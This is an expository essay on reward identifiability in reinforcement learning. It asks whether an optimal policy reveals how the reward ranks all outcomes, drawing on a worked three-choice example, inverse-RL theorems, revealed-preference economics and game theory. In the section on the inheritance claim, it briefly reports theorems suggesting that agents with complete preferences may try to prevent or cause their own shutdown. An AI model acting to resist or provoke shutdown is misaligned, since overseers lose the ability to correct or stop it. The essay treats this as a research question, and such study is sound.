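# Why Reward-Optimal Behavior Reveals Only the Top of a Reward Ordering

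## Rewards, policies and what it means to rank outcomes

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system, called an agent, by scoring the results of its actions. A reward function assigns the scores, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent to increase them. This method has produced programs that play Go and chess, and a closely related one trains language models to follow instructions. Because the scores are numbers, the reward function ranks every course of action open to the agent from best to worst. But the agent only needs to find the best one to get the most reward. If it reliably does so, has it also learned how the reward function ranks the others?

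*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) discusses a small textbook world, a grid of four squares by three with a goal in one square and a fire in another. The task is usually described as "reach the goal as quickly as possible". That settles what a good agent does, but not whether an agent that fails by walking straight into the fire is worse than one that fails by standing at the start forever.

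Someone who watches a successful agent is in much the same position. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, for an observer who sees a learner's actions but not its rewards. Their learner is "no-regret", meaning its average shortfall per step, compared with the best fixed action, shrinks towards zero. In the simplest setting, the observer can do nearly as well as the learner just by copying its previous action. But for any method of estimating the full reward function, there is some no-regret learner on which the total estimation error grows in proportion to time.

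These results are about what an outsider can recover from behavior. The trained system might still contain the ordering somewhere, and we need some definitions to ask whether it does.

### Trajectories, returns and policies

The standard model is the Markov decision process. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) describes it as having a finite set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each action in each state, and often a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that only the present state matters for what comes next. If something in the past affects the reward, the state has to include a record of it.

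A trajectory is the complete sequence of states and actions from the start of a task to its end. Its return is the total reward it collects. If the task discounts rewards, the return is the first reward, plus $\gamma$ times the second, plus $\gamma^2$ times the third, and so on. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) interpret returns as representing preferences, where one trajectory is preferred to another whenever its return is higher. The reward ordering is the ranking of all trajectories by return.

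Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 means nothing on its own. It gets its meaning from the preference ordering it helps to represent. Doubling every return leaves that ordering unchanged.

A policy is the rule that gives, for each state, the action the agent takes or the probability of each action. When chance is involved, one policy can lead to many different trajectories, so it is evaluated by its average return, called the expected return. A reward therefore produces a second ranking, of policies by expected return, and the two rankings are easy to confuse. Abel and colleagues treat them as separate kinds of task.

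The ranking of policies depends on the size of the trajectories' returns as well as their order. If three trajectories have returns of 8, 5 and 1, a policy that yields 8 or 1 with equal probability averages 4.5, which is worse than a policy that always yields 5. If the 8 is raised to 20, the trajectories stay in the same order, but the first policy now averages 10.5 and is the better of the two.

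The other difference concerns states that a policy never reaches. A policy also specifies what to do in those states, but this has no effect on the reward it earns from the start. Bowling and colleagues, in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), give an example with two states, where two policies do the same thing in the first state and different things in the second, which neither ever reaches. No reward function can give one policy a higher value than the other, even if a designer cares a good deal about what the agent would do in the second state.

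The word "optimal" has two senses in the literature. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines the agent's goal as maximizing expected reward from its initial state. A policy that achieves this is *optimal from the start*, whatever it would do in states it never reaches. Chi and colleagues use a stronger sense, in which an optimal policy gets the highest expected return from every state. Such a policy is *optimal in every state*. In these models, at least one such policy is always deterministic, meaning that it never randomizes. The stronger sense also constrains what the agent would do in states it never visits, so an argument about what optimal behavior reveals can succeed for one sense and fail for the other.

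### Complete preferences and the test by small improvement

A ranking is transitive if, whenever X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, X is also at least as good as Z. It is complete if, for any two options, one is better or they are equally good. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) gives the standard result that a ranking that meets both conditions places all the options in a single order, with ties allowed, given by one utility number per option. A reward ordering meets both conditions because the ordering of numbers is transitive and complete.

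Preferences may not rank every pair of outcomes. The same paper cites Robert Aumann's 1962 argument that forcing a decision on someone who cannot choose goes against that person's rationality. A person who cannot choose and a person who finds the options exactly equal both lack a preference. The usual way to tell them apart is to make one option slightly better and see whether the person now prefers it.

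In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) gives the example of a customer who has no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, but prefers mint with chocolate chips to plain mint. If the customer is indifferent between pistachio and plain mint, they will prefer mint choc chip to pistachio, because any improvement or worsening of one option, however small, breaks indifference. But the customer may still have no preference between pistachio and mint choc chip. In that case, the original lack of preference was what Thornley, in an earlier post called *The shutdown problem*, calls a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference that survives a small improvement or worsening of one of the options.

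Assigning one number to each flavor can't represent a preferential gap, because pistachio's number would have to equal both mint's and mint choc chip's, while mint choc chip's was greater than mint's. Preferences are complete if they contain no preferential gaps, so that any lack of preference is exact indifference, and incomplete otherwise.

It is less obvious what it means for an artificial agent to prefer something. Thornley uses a behavioral definition. An agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would deterministically choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if and only if it would choose between them stochastically. He states explicitly that he is using "preference" as a technical term for this pattern of behavior, and is not claiming that preference in the ordinary sense is nothing more than behavior. The definition doesn't refer to feelings or reasons. It depends on what the agent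 *would* choose if offered exactly those two options, so an agent can have a preference over a pair that nobody has ever offered it.

Others in the same debate use "preference" differently. The online essay *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* counts an agent as having no preference between A and B when it won't give up either to gain the other, and explicitly sets aside the interpretation that the agent picks at random. An agent that always kept whichever option it already had would lack a preference by that standard, even though it never chose at random. "Behavioral preference" is a convenient label for Thornley's notion.

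### Three choices in a row

A small example is enough to make most of the argument concrete. An agent makes three choices in a row, each time going left (L) or right (R), and then the task ends. Chance plays no part, there is no discounting, and all the reward arrives at the end. The state records the moves so far, which lets the final reward depend on all three of them. There are eight trajectories, with these returns:

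| Trajectory | LLL | RLL | RRL | LRL | RRR | LLR | RLR | LRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The ordering does not follow any simple rule about going left. RLL and LLR both contain two lefts but score 7 and 3. RRR contains none and still scores higher than LLR.

Now take the policy "always left". It produces LLL and collects 8, the highest return there is, so it is optimal from the start. It is also optimal in every state. To check this, go through the seven states in which the agent has a move to make and compare the best return still within reach after each move:

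| Moves so far | Best return after going left | Best return after going right |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8 (LLL) | 7 (RLL) |
| L | 8 (LLL) | 5 (LRL) |
| R | 7 (RLL) | 6 (RRL) |
| LL | 8 (LLL) | 3 (LLR) |
| LR | 5 (LRL) | 1 (LRR) |
| RL | 7 (RLL) | 2 (RLR) |
| RR | 6 (RRL) | 4 (RRR) |

Left is better in every row. Even in the state RR, which "always left" never reaches, an agent would do best by going left.

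The policy visits only the start, L and LL, which leaves four unvisited states. In each state it does visit, going right is an unchosen action, meaning one that is available but never taken. The example also shows how much the two senses of "optimal" differ. A deterministic policy fixes one move in each of seven states, so there are $2^7 = 128$ policies. Sixteen of them produce LLL and are therefore optimal from the start, because moves in the four unvisited states don't affect the outcome. Only "always left" is optimal in every state, since no row of the table has a tie.

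### The inheritance claim

The inheritance claim is that a policy trained on a reward ranks all options as that reward does. In the example, it implies that an agent trained until it always goes left would reliably take RRR if offered just RRR and LLR, because RRR earns 4 and LLR earns 3. The agent ordinarily never produces either trajectory. An agent that inherited the whole ordering would have complete preferences, since the ordering has no gaps. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* comes close to this in a parenthetical remark that a one-dimensional reward signal "presumably cannot incentivize a revealed preference gap".

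The claim matters because of a worry that future agents will resist being turned off. Thornley describes two theorems, one by Nate Soares and colleagues and one of his own, about agents that meet certain conditions, including having complete preferences. According to both theorems, such agents will rarely lack a preference about when shutdown happens, so they may try to prevent it or cause it. If the inheritance claim is true, any agent trained on a reward already meets the completeness condition. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, disputes on other grounds how much Thornley's result supports fears of catastrophe.

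## What an optimal policy fixes and what it leaves open

If we swap the returns of LRL and RRL in the three-choice example, LRL earns 6 and RRL earns 5, so the reward now ranks LRL above RRL instead of below it. But LLL still earns the most, 8, so "always left" is still the optimal policy.

Suppose for now that chance plays no part, so a deterministic policy produces a single trajectory. Call all the other trajectories the losers.

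1. A reward function gives every trajectory a return, and so ranks all of them.
2. A policy is optimal from the start if and only if no trajectory has a higher return than the one the policy produces.
3. Checking this means comparing the chosen trajectory with each loser. It never means comparing one loser with another.
4. So the losers' returns can change places, or change in any other way, and the policy stays optimal as long as none of them rises above the return of the chosen trajectory.
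5. If two losers have different returns, exchanging those returns reverses their order.

One policy can be optimal for two rewards that rank trajectories differently. Someone who knows only that the policy is optimal can't tell which reward produced it. If training guarantees only an optimal policy, it can result in the same policy for either reward.

One might object that "optimal from the start" is a weak standard, because it ignores what the policy would do in states it never reaches. But this particular exchange also survives the stronger standard. The table gives the best return still within reach after each move, before and after the exchange:

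| Moves so far | Left or right, before | Left or right, after |
|---|---|---|
| none | 8 or 7 | 8 or 7 |
| L | 8 or 5 | 8 or 6 |
| R | 7 or 6 | 7 or 5 |
| LL | 8 or 3 | 8 or 3 |
| LR | 5 or 1 | 6 or 1 |
| RL | 7 or 2 | 7 or 2 |
| RR | 6 or 4 | 5 or 4 |

Under both rewards, left is better in every row, so "always left" is optimal in every state. The agent never chooses directly between LRL and RRL. These trajectories diverge at the first move, where the optimal choice depends only on the best trajectory on each side, which is LLL on the left and RLL on the right.

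### Unchosen actions and unvisited states

In the states that "always left" visits every time it runs, optimality requires that going right lead to a return of at most 8, but it sets no lower limit. So it doesn't determine how bad a mistake would be, or which of two mistakes is worse. Under the original returns, an agent that mistakenly goes right on its second move and then does as well as it can gets 5, from LRL. An agent that makes this mistake only on its last move gets 3, from LLR. If LRL and LLR exchange returns, the later mistake becomes the less harmful one, and "always left" is still optimal in every state.

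"Always left" never visits the states R, LR, RL and RR, so it can be optimal from the start without being optimal in every state. If we exchange the returns of RRL and RRR, so that RRR earns 6 and RRL earns 4, "always left" is still optimal from the start, but an agent in RR would do better to go right. From a policy that is optimal in every state, we can therefore learn something about how RRL and RRR compare that we can't learn from its behavior from the start. Still, each unvisited state adds only a comparison between the best trajectory through its left branch and the best through its right, and none of these comparisons is between LRL and RRL.

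The stronger sense requires an extra assumption. If training always begins at the start state, good moves in RR earn reward only when the agent strays there while it is still learning.

### Rewards that share an ordering, and rewards that share an optimum

In the three-choice example, a designer can set each trajectory's return separately because all the reward arrives at the end and the state records every move. But in most tasks, trajectories share steps, so changing the reward for one step changes the return of every trajectory that includes it.

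Optimal behavior can reveal more of the ranking when the reward for each move doesn't depend on earlier moves. Suppose an agent goes left or right twice, and left earns a higher reward both times. Then LL is the best trajectory and RR is the worst, so an optimal policy reveals both the top and the bottom of the ranking. It doesn't reveal the order of LR and RL. If left earns 3 on the first move and 1 on the second, and right earns nothing, LR beats RL by 3 to 1. If the two rewards for left are swapped, the optimal policy stays the same, but RL beats LR.

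Abel and colleagues found a similar link in a world with two states and two actions. Suppose a designer wants the agent to use each action in exactly one state. Two of the four policies do this, but any reward that makes both optimal also makes the other two optimal, so no reward can single out that pair.

The suboptimal options can't always be reordered freely, so the general claim needs a theorem. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) provides two. Inverse reinforcement learning infers an agent's reward function from its behavior, so it matters which rewards lead to the same behavior. The paper considers environments with finitely many states and actions, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and no unreachable states. It uses "optimal" in the stronger sense, meaning optimal in every state.

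By the paper's Theorem 26, two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced the first of these, potential shaping, in 1999. It gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adjusts the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$:

$$R_2(s,a,s') = R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

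The agent gains a state's potential on entering it and loses the same amount on leaving. In the three-choice example, which has no discounting, suppose L has a potential of 2 and every other state has a potential of 0. Moving left first now gives a reward of 2, and the next move subtracts 2 in either direction. The rewards for LLL are 2, −2 and 8, so the total is still 8. Over a complete trajectory, all the potentials cancel except the starting state's, so the total for every trajectory from the same starting state changes by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$.

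Positive linear scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number, $R_2 = c\,R_1$. With $c = 10$, the eight returns run from 80 down to 10 and keep the same order.

S'-redistribution takes its name from $S'$, the symbol for a next state that depends on chance. It allows any change that keeps the average reward for each action in each state the same:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_1(s,a,S')] = \mathbb{E}[R_2(s,a,S')]$$

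When outcomes depend on chance, even the full ordering of policies doesn't determine the ordering of trajectories. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability. Rewards of 4 for A and 0 for B average 2, and so do rewards of 1 for A and 3 for B, so switching from the first scheme to the second changes no policy's expected return. But other things being equal, a trajectory that reaches A ranks above one that reaches B under the first scheme and below it under the second.

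Theorem 27 covers rewards that need only share their optimal policies. This holds exactly when they differ by what Skalse and Abate call an optimality-preserving transformation, which is a much looser relation. It requires some function $\Psi$ that gives every state a number, such that for every state and action

$$\mathbb{E}[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\Psi(S')] \le \Psi(s),$$

with equality if and only if the action is optimal under $R_1$. In other words, someone constructing $R_2$ can start by giving each state any value at all. The actions that used to be optimal must then earn exactly enough, counting the value of the state they lead to, to match the value of the state they start from. All other actions must fall short, and it doesn't matter by how much.

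For example, suppose an agent chooses once among three actions that give rewards of 10, 6 and 2 and end the task. If the state's value changes to 3, the first action's reward must now be 3, but the others could be −50 and 2.9. The first action is still the best, but the second now ranks below the third, and its reward is 53 below the best instead of 4. Scaling and shaping couldn't do this, because they keep the differences between the actions in proportion.

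Those distances help show how the two theorems differ. An action's gap is the best expected return available from the state minus the best available after taking that action, so optimal actions have a gap of zero. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that the gaps determine the reward up to potential shaping and S'-redistribution. Together with Theorem 26, this means two rewards order policies alike exactly when their gaps agree up to one common factor. To share their optimal policies, they only need to agree on which gaps are zero. In the three-choice example, the gaps for going right, reading down the table, were 1, 3, 1, 5, 4, 5 and 2. After the exchange they are 1, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5 and 1. All are still positive, so the optimal policy is unchanged, but no common factor turns the first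 list into the second.

Counting adjustable numbers gives some idea of how much looser the second condition is. Take an environment with ten states, four actions in each state, and a single best action everywhere. If we ignore S'-redistribution, a reward function consists of 40 numbers, the average reward for each action in each state. Reward functions that share its policy ordering have 11 adjustable numbers, the ten potentials and the scale, while those that share its optimal policy have all 40, namely ten state values and thirty gaps that can each be any positive number.

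Skalse and Abate also prove that this looseness affects nearly every environment, including those where trajectories share steps. Every environment, except one with a single state and two actions, has two rewards with the same optimal policies but different policy orderings. In the exception, a policy is the probability of taking the first action, so knowing which action is better determines the whole ordering. They don't calculate how much two such orderings can differ, because that would be hard, but they expect the difference to be large in typical cases.

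### What can be read off the policy

Skalse and colleagues (2023) study what an observer could learn about a reward from unlimited data. According to their Theorem 3.2, an optimal policy that takes every optimal action with positive probability determines the reward up to optimality-preserving transformations. A complete list of the optimal policies gives no further information about the reward.

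Here the observer has the whole policy, including the actions it would take in unvisited states. Theorem 3.6 deals with an observer who sees only the trajectories the policy produces. This observer learns which actions are optimal in the visited states but cannot rule out any set of optimal actions elsewhere. Anyone who knows only that a policy is optimal from the start is in much the same position.

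That still doesn't make the rewards in unvisited states completely arbitrary. As Skalse and colleagues explain, the rewards for moving from visited states into unvisited ones may have to "compensate" for what lies beyond. Suppose the reward at the end of RRL is 100 instead of 6. An agent at the start should now go right, so "always left" is no longer optimal. To make it optimal again, we could subtract 93 from the reward for a first move to the right. RRL then returns 7 in total, and LLL is the best trajectory again. But an agent already in R should still go right, because the subtraction only affects the move into R. So the observer can't tell what is best in R or how much reward is available there, only that the reward for moving there is low enough to make the trip not worthwhile.

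### Ties, zero rewards and hidden codes

Swapping two suboptimal policies in the ordering changes nothing if they have the same return, and ties sometimes make it possible to infer the whole ordering from the optimal policy. Skalse and Abate give the example of one state with three actions, where we can tell from the optimal policy that the first two are both optimal. The third must be worse, which completes the ranking. If we can tell that every action is optimal in every state, all policies are equally good and the ordering is again complete. Skalse and Abate describe such cases as marginal.

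Ties can also make behavior less informative. The two examples assume that the policy takes every optimal action. If it takes only one of several equally good actions, an action it doesn't take might be worse or just as good. Skalse and Abate show that such a policy doesn't even identify which other policies are optimal.

Ng and Russell pointed out an extreme case in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000). If the reward is always zero, every policy is optimal, including both "always left" and "always right", because no outcome is better than any other.

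The core argument would be much less interesting if it depended on rewards like the zero reward. Skalse and colleagues rule out the zero reward by assuming that the policy takes every optimal action, which under a zero reward would mean taking every action. This assumption does not rule out swapping LRL and RRL, because left is the only optimal move in every state both before and after the swap.

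An optimal policy can also reveal the whole reward if its action probabilities encode it. Suppose LLR also paid 8. In the state LL, left and right would then be equally good, and any mixture of the two would be optimal. A policy could go left there with probability 0.87654821, whose digits after the decimal point are the eight returns in the order of the example's first table. This policy is optimal, and anyone who knows the code can read the entire reward from it. Skalse and colleagues mention this possibility and exclude it by assuming that the policy depends on the reward only through the set of optimal actions in each state. A policy that only has to be optimal from the start state can encode the reward without a tie, because it can behave in any way in unvisited states without losing reward.

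A policy can be optimal without encoding the reward ordering, but an optimal policy may still encode it. If trained policies do encode it, the explanation has to come from how training works or from a departure from strict optimality. For example, a policy might sometimes take worse actions, but take them less often the worse they are.

### When chance is involved

When chance is involved, the second step of the argument has to refer to expected returns, which further weakens the connection between behavior and the ranking of trajectories.

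In the earlier choice between a certain 5 and an even chance of 8 or 1, raising the 8 to 20 made the gamble the better policy without changing the order of the three trajectories. So a full ranking of the trajectories that can occur isn't enough to determine the best policy either. Skalse and colleagues find that most kinds of data they study contain enough information to compute an optimal policy. Error-free comparisons between trajectories are an exception because they give only the order of the returns, and in a random environment the best policy can also depend on the distances between them.

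When the prize is 20, the optimal policy also produces the worst of the three trajectories, which returns 1, half the time. An observer would therefore be wrong to assume that the agent always ends up with a top-ranked trajectory. In random environments, optimal behavior reveals the top of the ranking of *policies*, but the trajectories those policies produce can fall anywhere in the ranking of trajectories.

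### Two other routes to the same point

The same problem arises in *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023* (Kosoy, 2023), which describes a program for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents. Part of the program is to infer an agent's utility function, which scores whole histories much as a return does, from its policy. But any policy is optimal for a utility function that rewards following exactly that policy. Kosoy addresses this by penalizing complicated utility functions, since one that spells out an entire policy is about as complicated as the policy itself.

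A preference for simple rewards can still misrank the suboptimal sequences. In the three-choice example, a reward of one point for each left is very simple and makes "always left" optimal in every state. But it ranks LLR above RRL, while the actual reward gives RRL 6 and LLR 3.

Kosoy then conjectured that AIXI's policy nearly determines its utility. AIXI is an ideal agent that maximizes expected utility while giving more weight to simpler hypotheses about its environment. Under the conjecture, if one policy is AIXI's policy for two different utilities, then in the neighborhood of any history one utility is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant.

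A reader, Frank_R, asked whether one could change the utility slightly somewhere far from the optimal policy. In Go, for instance, scoring some weird position −1.01 instead of −1 shouldn't affect the winning strategy. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture as stated was "obviously false". Her counterexample is a second utility that matches the first except after some action the policy never takes, where it is zero. Utilities in her setting run from 0 to 1, so this gives the unchosen action the lowest possible value, and the policy remains optimal.

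She suggested four repairs. The utility could depend only on what the agent observes and not on its actions, or it could come from a special class that she calls instrumental reward functions. The conclusion could be weakened to cover only histories that the policy actually produces. Or the policy could be required to be optimal in every state, including those off its own path, and not only from the start. Even if this last repair made the conjecture true, it wouldn't recover a whole reward ordering. The conjecture lets the multiple and the constant differ from one neighborhood of histories to another, so two utilities can satisfy it and still rank distant histories differently, as the rewards before and after the exchange of LRL and RRL do.

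The other route comes from robotics and imitation learning, where a system learns by copying an expert. In *A Ranking Game for Imitation Learning*, Sikchi, Saran and colleagues (2022) note that even an infinite amount of expert data "cannot imply a total ordering over trajectories as preferences can". Microsoft Research's post about the work, *Unifying learning from preferences and demonstration via a ranking game* (2023), explains that this is a problem in practice. A robot that has seen only expert behavior has examples of the best behavior, but it can't tell which of two imperfect attempts of its own is closer to what the expert wanted. The proposed remedy is to add rankings of pairs of behaviors. One part of the system learns a reward that agrees with these rankings, and another part learns a policy that maximizes that reward.

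### What the designer wanted

Whether this is a problem depends on what the designer wanted. Abel and colleagues distinguish three things a person might mean by a task. The designer may have a set of acceptable policies and want the agent to learn one of them. The designer may instead rank policies, with some great, some good and some to be strictly avoided. Or the designer may rank trajectories. In their example, the agent should reach the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, reach a subgoal in under twenty.

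A designer who only wants LLL can use either reward, because an agent that always goes left is a complete success whether LRL or RRL is ranked higher. A designer who thinks RRL would be a much worse failure than LRL has a reason to choose between the two rewards, and can easily write that preference into the reward. But the designer can't infer from the agent's perfect behavior that it has picked up the preference. Abel and colleagues count a reward as expressing a task when the returns or expected returns it assigns fit the task, and they deliberately leave the learning process aside. So a reward can meet their criterion for a complete ordering of trajectories while an agent that is optimal for that reward reflects only the top of that ordering.

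The lower ranks matter if training doesn't find an optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues point out that practical reinforcement learning algorithms often can't guarantee a globally optimal policy, and that it may therefore be prudent to get the whole policy ordering right. If an agent never discovers LLL or RLL, the best trajectory it can find is RRL under the original reward and LRL after the exchange, so the two rewards train it to do different things.

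## How much more is revealed when more choices are posed

In the three-choice example, we can count how many orderings each kind of optimal behavior leaves possible. If no two of the eight trajectories tie, there are 8! = 40,320 ways to rank them. Suppose someone knows the task but not the returns, and learns that "always left" is optimal from the start. LLL must then come first, but the other seven can follow in any order, which leaves 7! = 5,040 orderings.

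If "always left" is optimal in every state, only 315 remain. Each of the seven states imposes one condition, and each condition halves the count:

1. Four states have one move left. In LL, left is the better move if LLL ranks above LLR. This holds in exactly half of all orderings, because exchanging LLL and LLR turns every ordering where it holds into one where it fails. The conditions in LR, RL and RR concern three other pairs, so each of them halves the count again, and 40,320 / 16 = 2,520.
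2. In L, the best trajectory on the left is now LLL and the best on the right is LRL, so LLL must rank above LRL. Exchanging LLL with LRL and LLR with LRR reverses this comparison without disturbing the first four conditions, so half of the remaining orderings meet it. The same goes for R, where RLL must rank above RRL. That leaves 2,520 / 4 = 630.
3. At the start, LLL must rank above RLL. Exchanging every trajectory that begins with L for the matching one that begins with R shows that this is true of half the 630, or 315.

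An agent that also chose correctly from each of the 28 possible pairs of trajectories would leave only one ordering. If all the orderings were equally likely to begin with, each halving is worth one bit of information:

| What we know about the agent | Orderings left | Bits revealed | Pairs settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Always left" is optimal from the start | 5,040 | 3 | 7 of 28 |
| "Always left" is optimal in every state | 315 | 7 | 12 of 28 |
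| It chooses correctly from every pair | 1 | 15.3 | 28 of 28 |

The number of bits equals the number of two-way choices. "Always left" makes three choices when it runs, and a complete policy specifies seven. The seven pairs in the first row rank LLL above every other outcome. The second row adds five more: RLL ranks above RLR, RRL and RRR, LRL ranks above LRR, and RRL ranks above RRR. The order within each of the other 16 pairs remains undetermined. For instance, LLR differs from LLL only in the last move, but it could be second best or worst of all.

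For LRL and RRL, the pair exchanged earlier, the evidence favors the wrong order. Of the 315 orderings, 210 put LRL above RRL, because RRL has to rank below both LLL and RLL, while LRL only has to rank below LLL. The actual reward's ordering is one of the other 105, which put RRL above LRL.

How much of the ordering is revealed depends on which choices the agent faces, as well as how many. Suppose we offer the agent all eight trajectories, remove the one it takes, offer the remaining seven, and continue until it has chosen between the last two. These seven choices reveal the whole ordering. The task also poses seven choices, but they reveal less because the agent often picks the same trajectory again. LLL is the best trajectory still within reach in three of the seven states, and RLL in two.

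### What a menu reveals

Economists call this problem revealed preference and have studied it since Paul Samuelson's work in 1938. They ask what we can infer about a person's preferences from their choices. Each choice is from a menu, the set of options available at the time. Eight options make 247 menus with at least two items. The three-choice task contains seven of these, and an agent following "always left" encounters three: all eight trajectories, the four that begin with L, and the two that begin with LL.

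A choice from a single menu reveals the winner but not how the losers compare with each other. Kenneth Arrow in 1959 and Amartya Sen in 1971 studied the opposite extreme, where we know what the person would choose from every menu. As Schenone (2024) restates their result in *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference*, the choices fit a complete and transitive ranking exactly when they satisfy the weak axiom of revealed preference. We can then read the ranking off the choices from two-item menus.

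Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, state the axiom for two menus that both contain a and b. If a person chooses a from the first menu and b from the second, then a must also be among the person's choices from the second. For someone who always picks a single option, this means that removing unchosen options never changes the choice.

People can violate the axiom. Schenone recalls a diner, invented by Luce and Raiffa, who prefers chicken to steak tartare when those are the only dishes. If the restaurant also serves frog legs, the diner orders the steak tartare, because frog legs are a sign of a good kitchen. So we need an assumption about the agent even to infer that it would take LLL over RRR if offered just those two. The reward ranks LLL above RRR whatever else is available, since 8 is more than 4. But a policy that is optimal for the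 original task may never have been tested on a choice between just those two.

Most real data fall somewhere between one menu and all of them. In *Bounded rationality and limited data sets*, de Clippel and Rozen (2021) point out that a complete experiment with ten options would take 1,013 menus. They argue that observed choices are consistent with a theory only if the theory also allows some choice from every unobserved menu. Suppose a person picks a over b, b over c, and c over a. Each choice fits the theory that people never pick an option beaten by another on the menu. But on a menu of all three, every option is beaten by another, so the theory allows no choice.

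The theory that people follow a single ranking doesn't have this problem, because any ranking that fits the observed choices also predicts a choice from every other menu. But many rankings may fit, and they predict different choices. After one choice from the menu of eight, half of the 5,040 remaining rankings predict that the agent would take LRL over RRL, and half predict the reverse.

What a choice reveals also depends on how the person chooses. De Clippel and Rozen consider someone who picks a from a menu of a, b, d and e, but picks b from a menu of just a and b. No single ranking can explain both choices unless the person overlooks some options. In that case, the person must have noticed at least one of d and e on the longer menu and must prefer a to it, but we can't tell which one.

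Rubinstein and Salant give a simpler case, in which someone receives the files of two candidates in a pile and picks the top one. An observer may conclude that the person prefers that candidate, when in fact the person always takes the top file. Here we could separate the two explanations by presenting the same two files again in the opposite order.

Offering choices between pairs can also reveal a preferential gap. In one of Schenone's examples, a traveler picks Amsterdam over Brussels, but might pick either option when Korea is paired with one of those cities. Schenone treats this as a failure of transitivity, because revealed preference in that framework is complete by definition, as the traveler always picks something from a pair. In Thornley's terms it looks like a preferential gap, because the traveler has no preference between Brussels and Korea, and still has none when Brussels is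 replaced by Amsterdam, which the traveler prefers to Brussels.

We need the choices from all three pairs to see this. From the full menu, the traveler picks Amsterdam or Korea. Someone with complete preferences who was exactly indifferent between those two and liked Brussels less would do the same, so we can't tell from one menu whether the preferences behind the choice are complete.

When there are infinitely many options, even a very long list of choices may not be enough to reveal a person's preference. *Preference Identification* (2018) argues that, in general, large but finite data don't closely approximate the preference, even when an infinite sequence of choices would determine it exactly. It also gives conditions under which finite data are enough, and finds that utility functions are harder to recover than preferences.

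### Choices that never arise in a game

Game theory has a version of this distinction between the two senses of "optimal". In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. A strategy includes plans for situations that never arise, and a player can often change those plans without doing worse.

Suppose a shop is considering opening in a town that already has one. If the newcomer stays out, it earns 1 and the existing shop earns 5. If it enters, the existing shop can start a price war, which leaves both with 0, or share the market, which gives both 2. In one Nash equilibrium, the newcomer stays out because the existing shop plans to respond to entry with a price war. The existing shop never has to carry out this plan, so this would still be an equilibrium if a price war cost the existing shop 100. An observer who sees the newcomer stay out, and knows only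 that the two are in a Nash equilibrium, therefore can't infer whether the existing shop prefers a price war or sharing.

Subgame perfection, a stricter standard introduced by Reinhard Selten, requires the strategies to form an equilibrium from every point in the game, including points the players never reach. Under this standard, the existing shop must plan to share, and the newcomer enters. If we treat the three-choice task as a game with one player, the 16 policies that are optimal from the start are its Nash equilibria, and "always left" is the only one that is subgame perfect.

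Subgame perfection lets us infer from the existing shop's plan that it prefers sharing to a price war. But the shop can never choose the outcome it likes best, having the town to itself, so neither its moves nor its plans reveal how it ranks that outcome.

Rubinstein and Salant give an example where two players each choose a or b. Both players like it best when both choose a, next best when both choose b, and least when they choose differently. If the other player chooses a, the first player's choice of a reveals that they prefer matching on a to a mismatch. The same is true for b. But the first player never gets to choose between both playing a and both playing b, because that would mean choosing the other player's move too. An agent's environment often limits the outcomes it can choose between in the same way.

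### Changing the environment

An experimenter can rarely hand an agent two trajectories and ask it to pick one, but may be able to change where the agent's actions lead while keeping the reward the same. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent that takes the shortest path through a maze to a square x. Its behavior fits two explanations: x may be the only square with a reward, or another square, y, may have a smaller reward, and the agent would pass through y whenever it lay on a shortest path to x. When the walls are moved, the agent's route shows that y is rewarding too. A third maze shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

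Amin and Singh assume that the reward depends only on the state. They prove that two such rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment if and only if one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. An experimenter who can build any environment can recover a non-constant reward up to that multiple and added constant. A constant reward, such as zero, fits any behavior.

The procedure has two stages. In the first, the experimenter pairs up the states. In each pair, one action keeps the agent where it is and the other moves it to the partner state, so the agent's choice shows which state has the higher reward. One environment can test all the pairs at once. Three environments are enough to find the best of eight states, as in a knockout tournament, and a similar search finds the worst.

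In the second stage, the agent has two options in each of the remaining states. It can stay there forever, or it can take a gamble that leads permanently to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best state otherwise. The experimenter adjusts $\alpha$ to find the point where the agent switches. Suppose the eight rewards are the numbers from 1 to 8. In the state with a reward of 5, the agent gambles when $\alpha$ is below 3/7 and stays when it is above, because at 3/7 the gamble is worth exactly

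$$\tfrac{3}{7}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{4}{7}\cdot 8 = 5.$$

The gambles therefore reveal the distances between rewards, which choices between guaranteed outcomes can't do. The number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error.

In practice, an experimenter might only be able to move walls. Amin and Singh simulated this in ten-by-ten mazes where one square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. They first tried to infer the rewards from one maze at a time, across many mazes and settings. Even the best attempt was off by more than 5 on at least one square.

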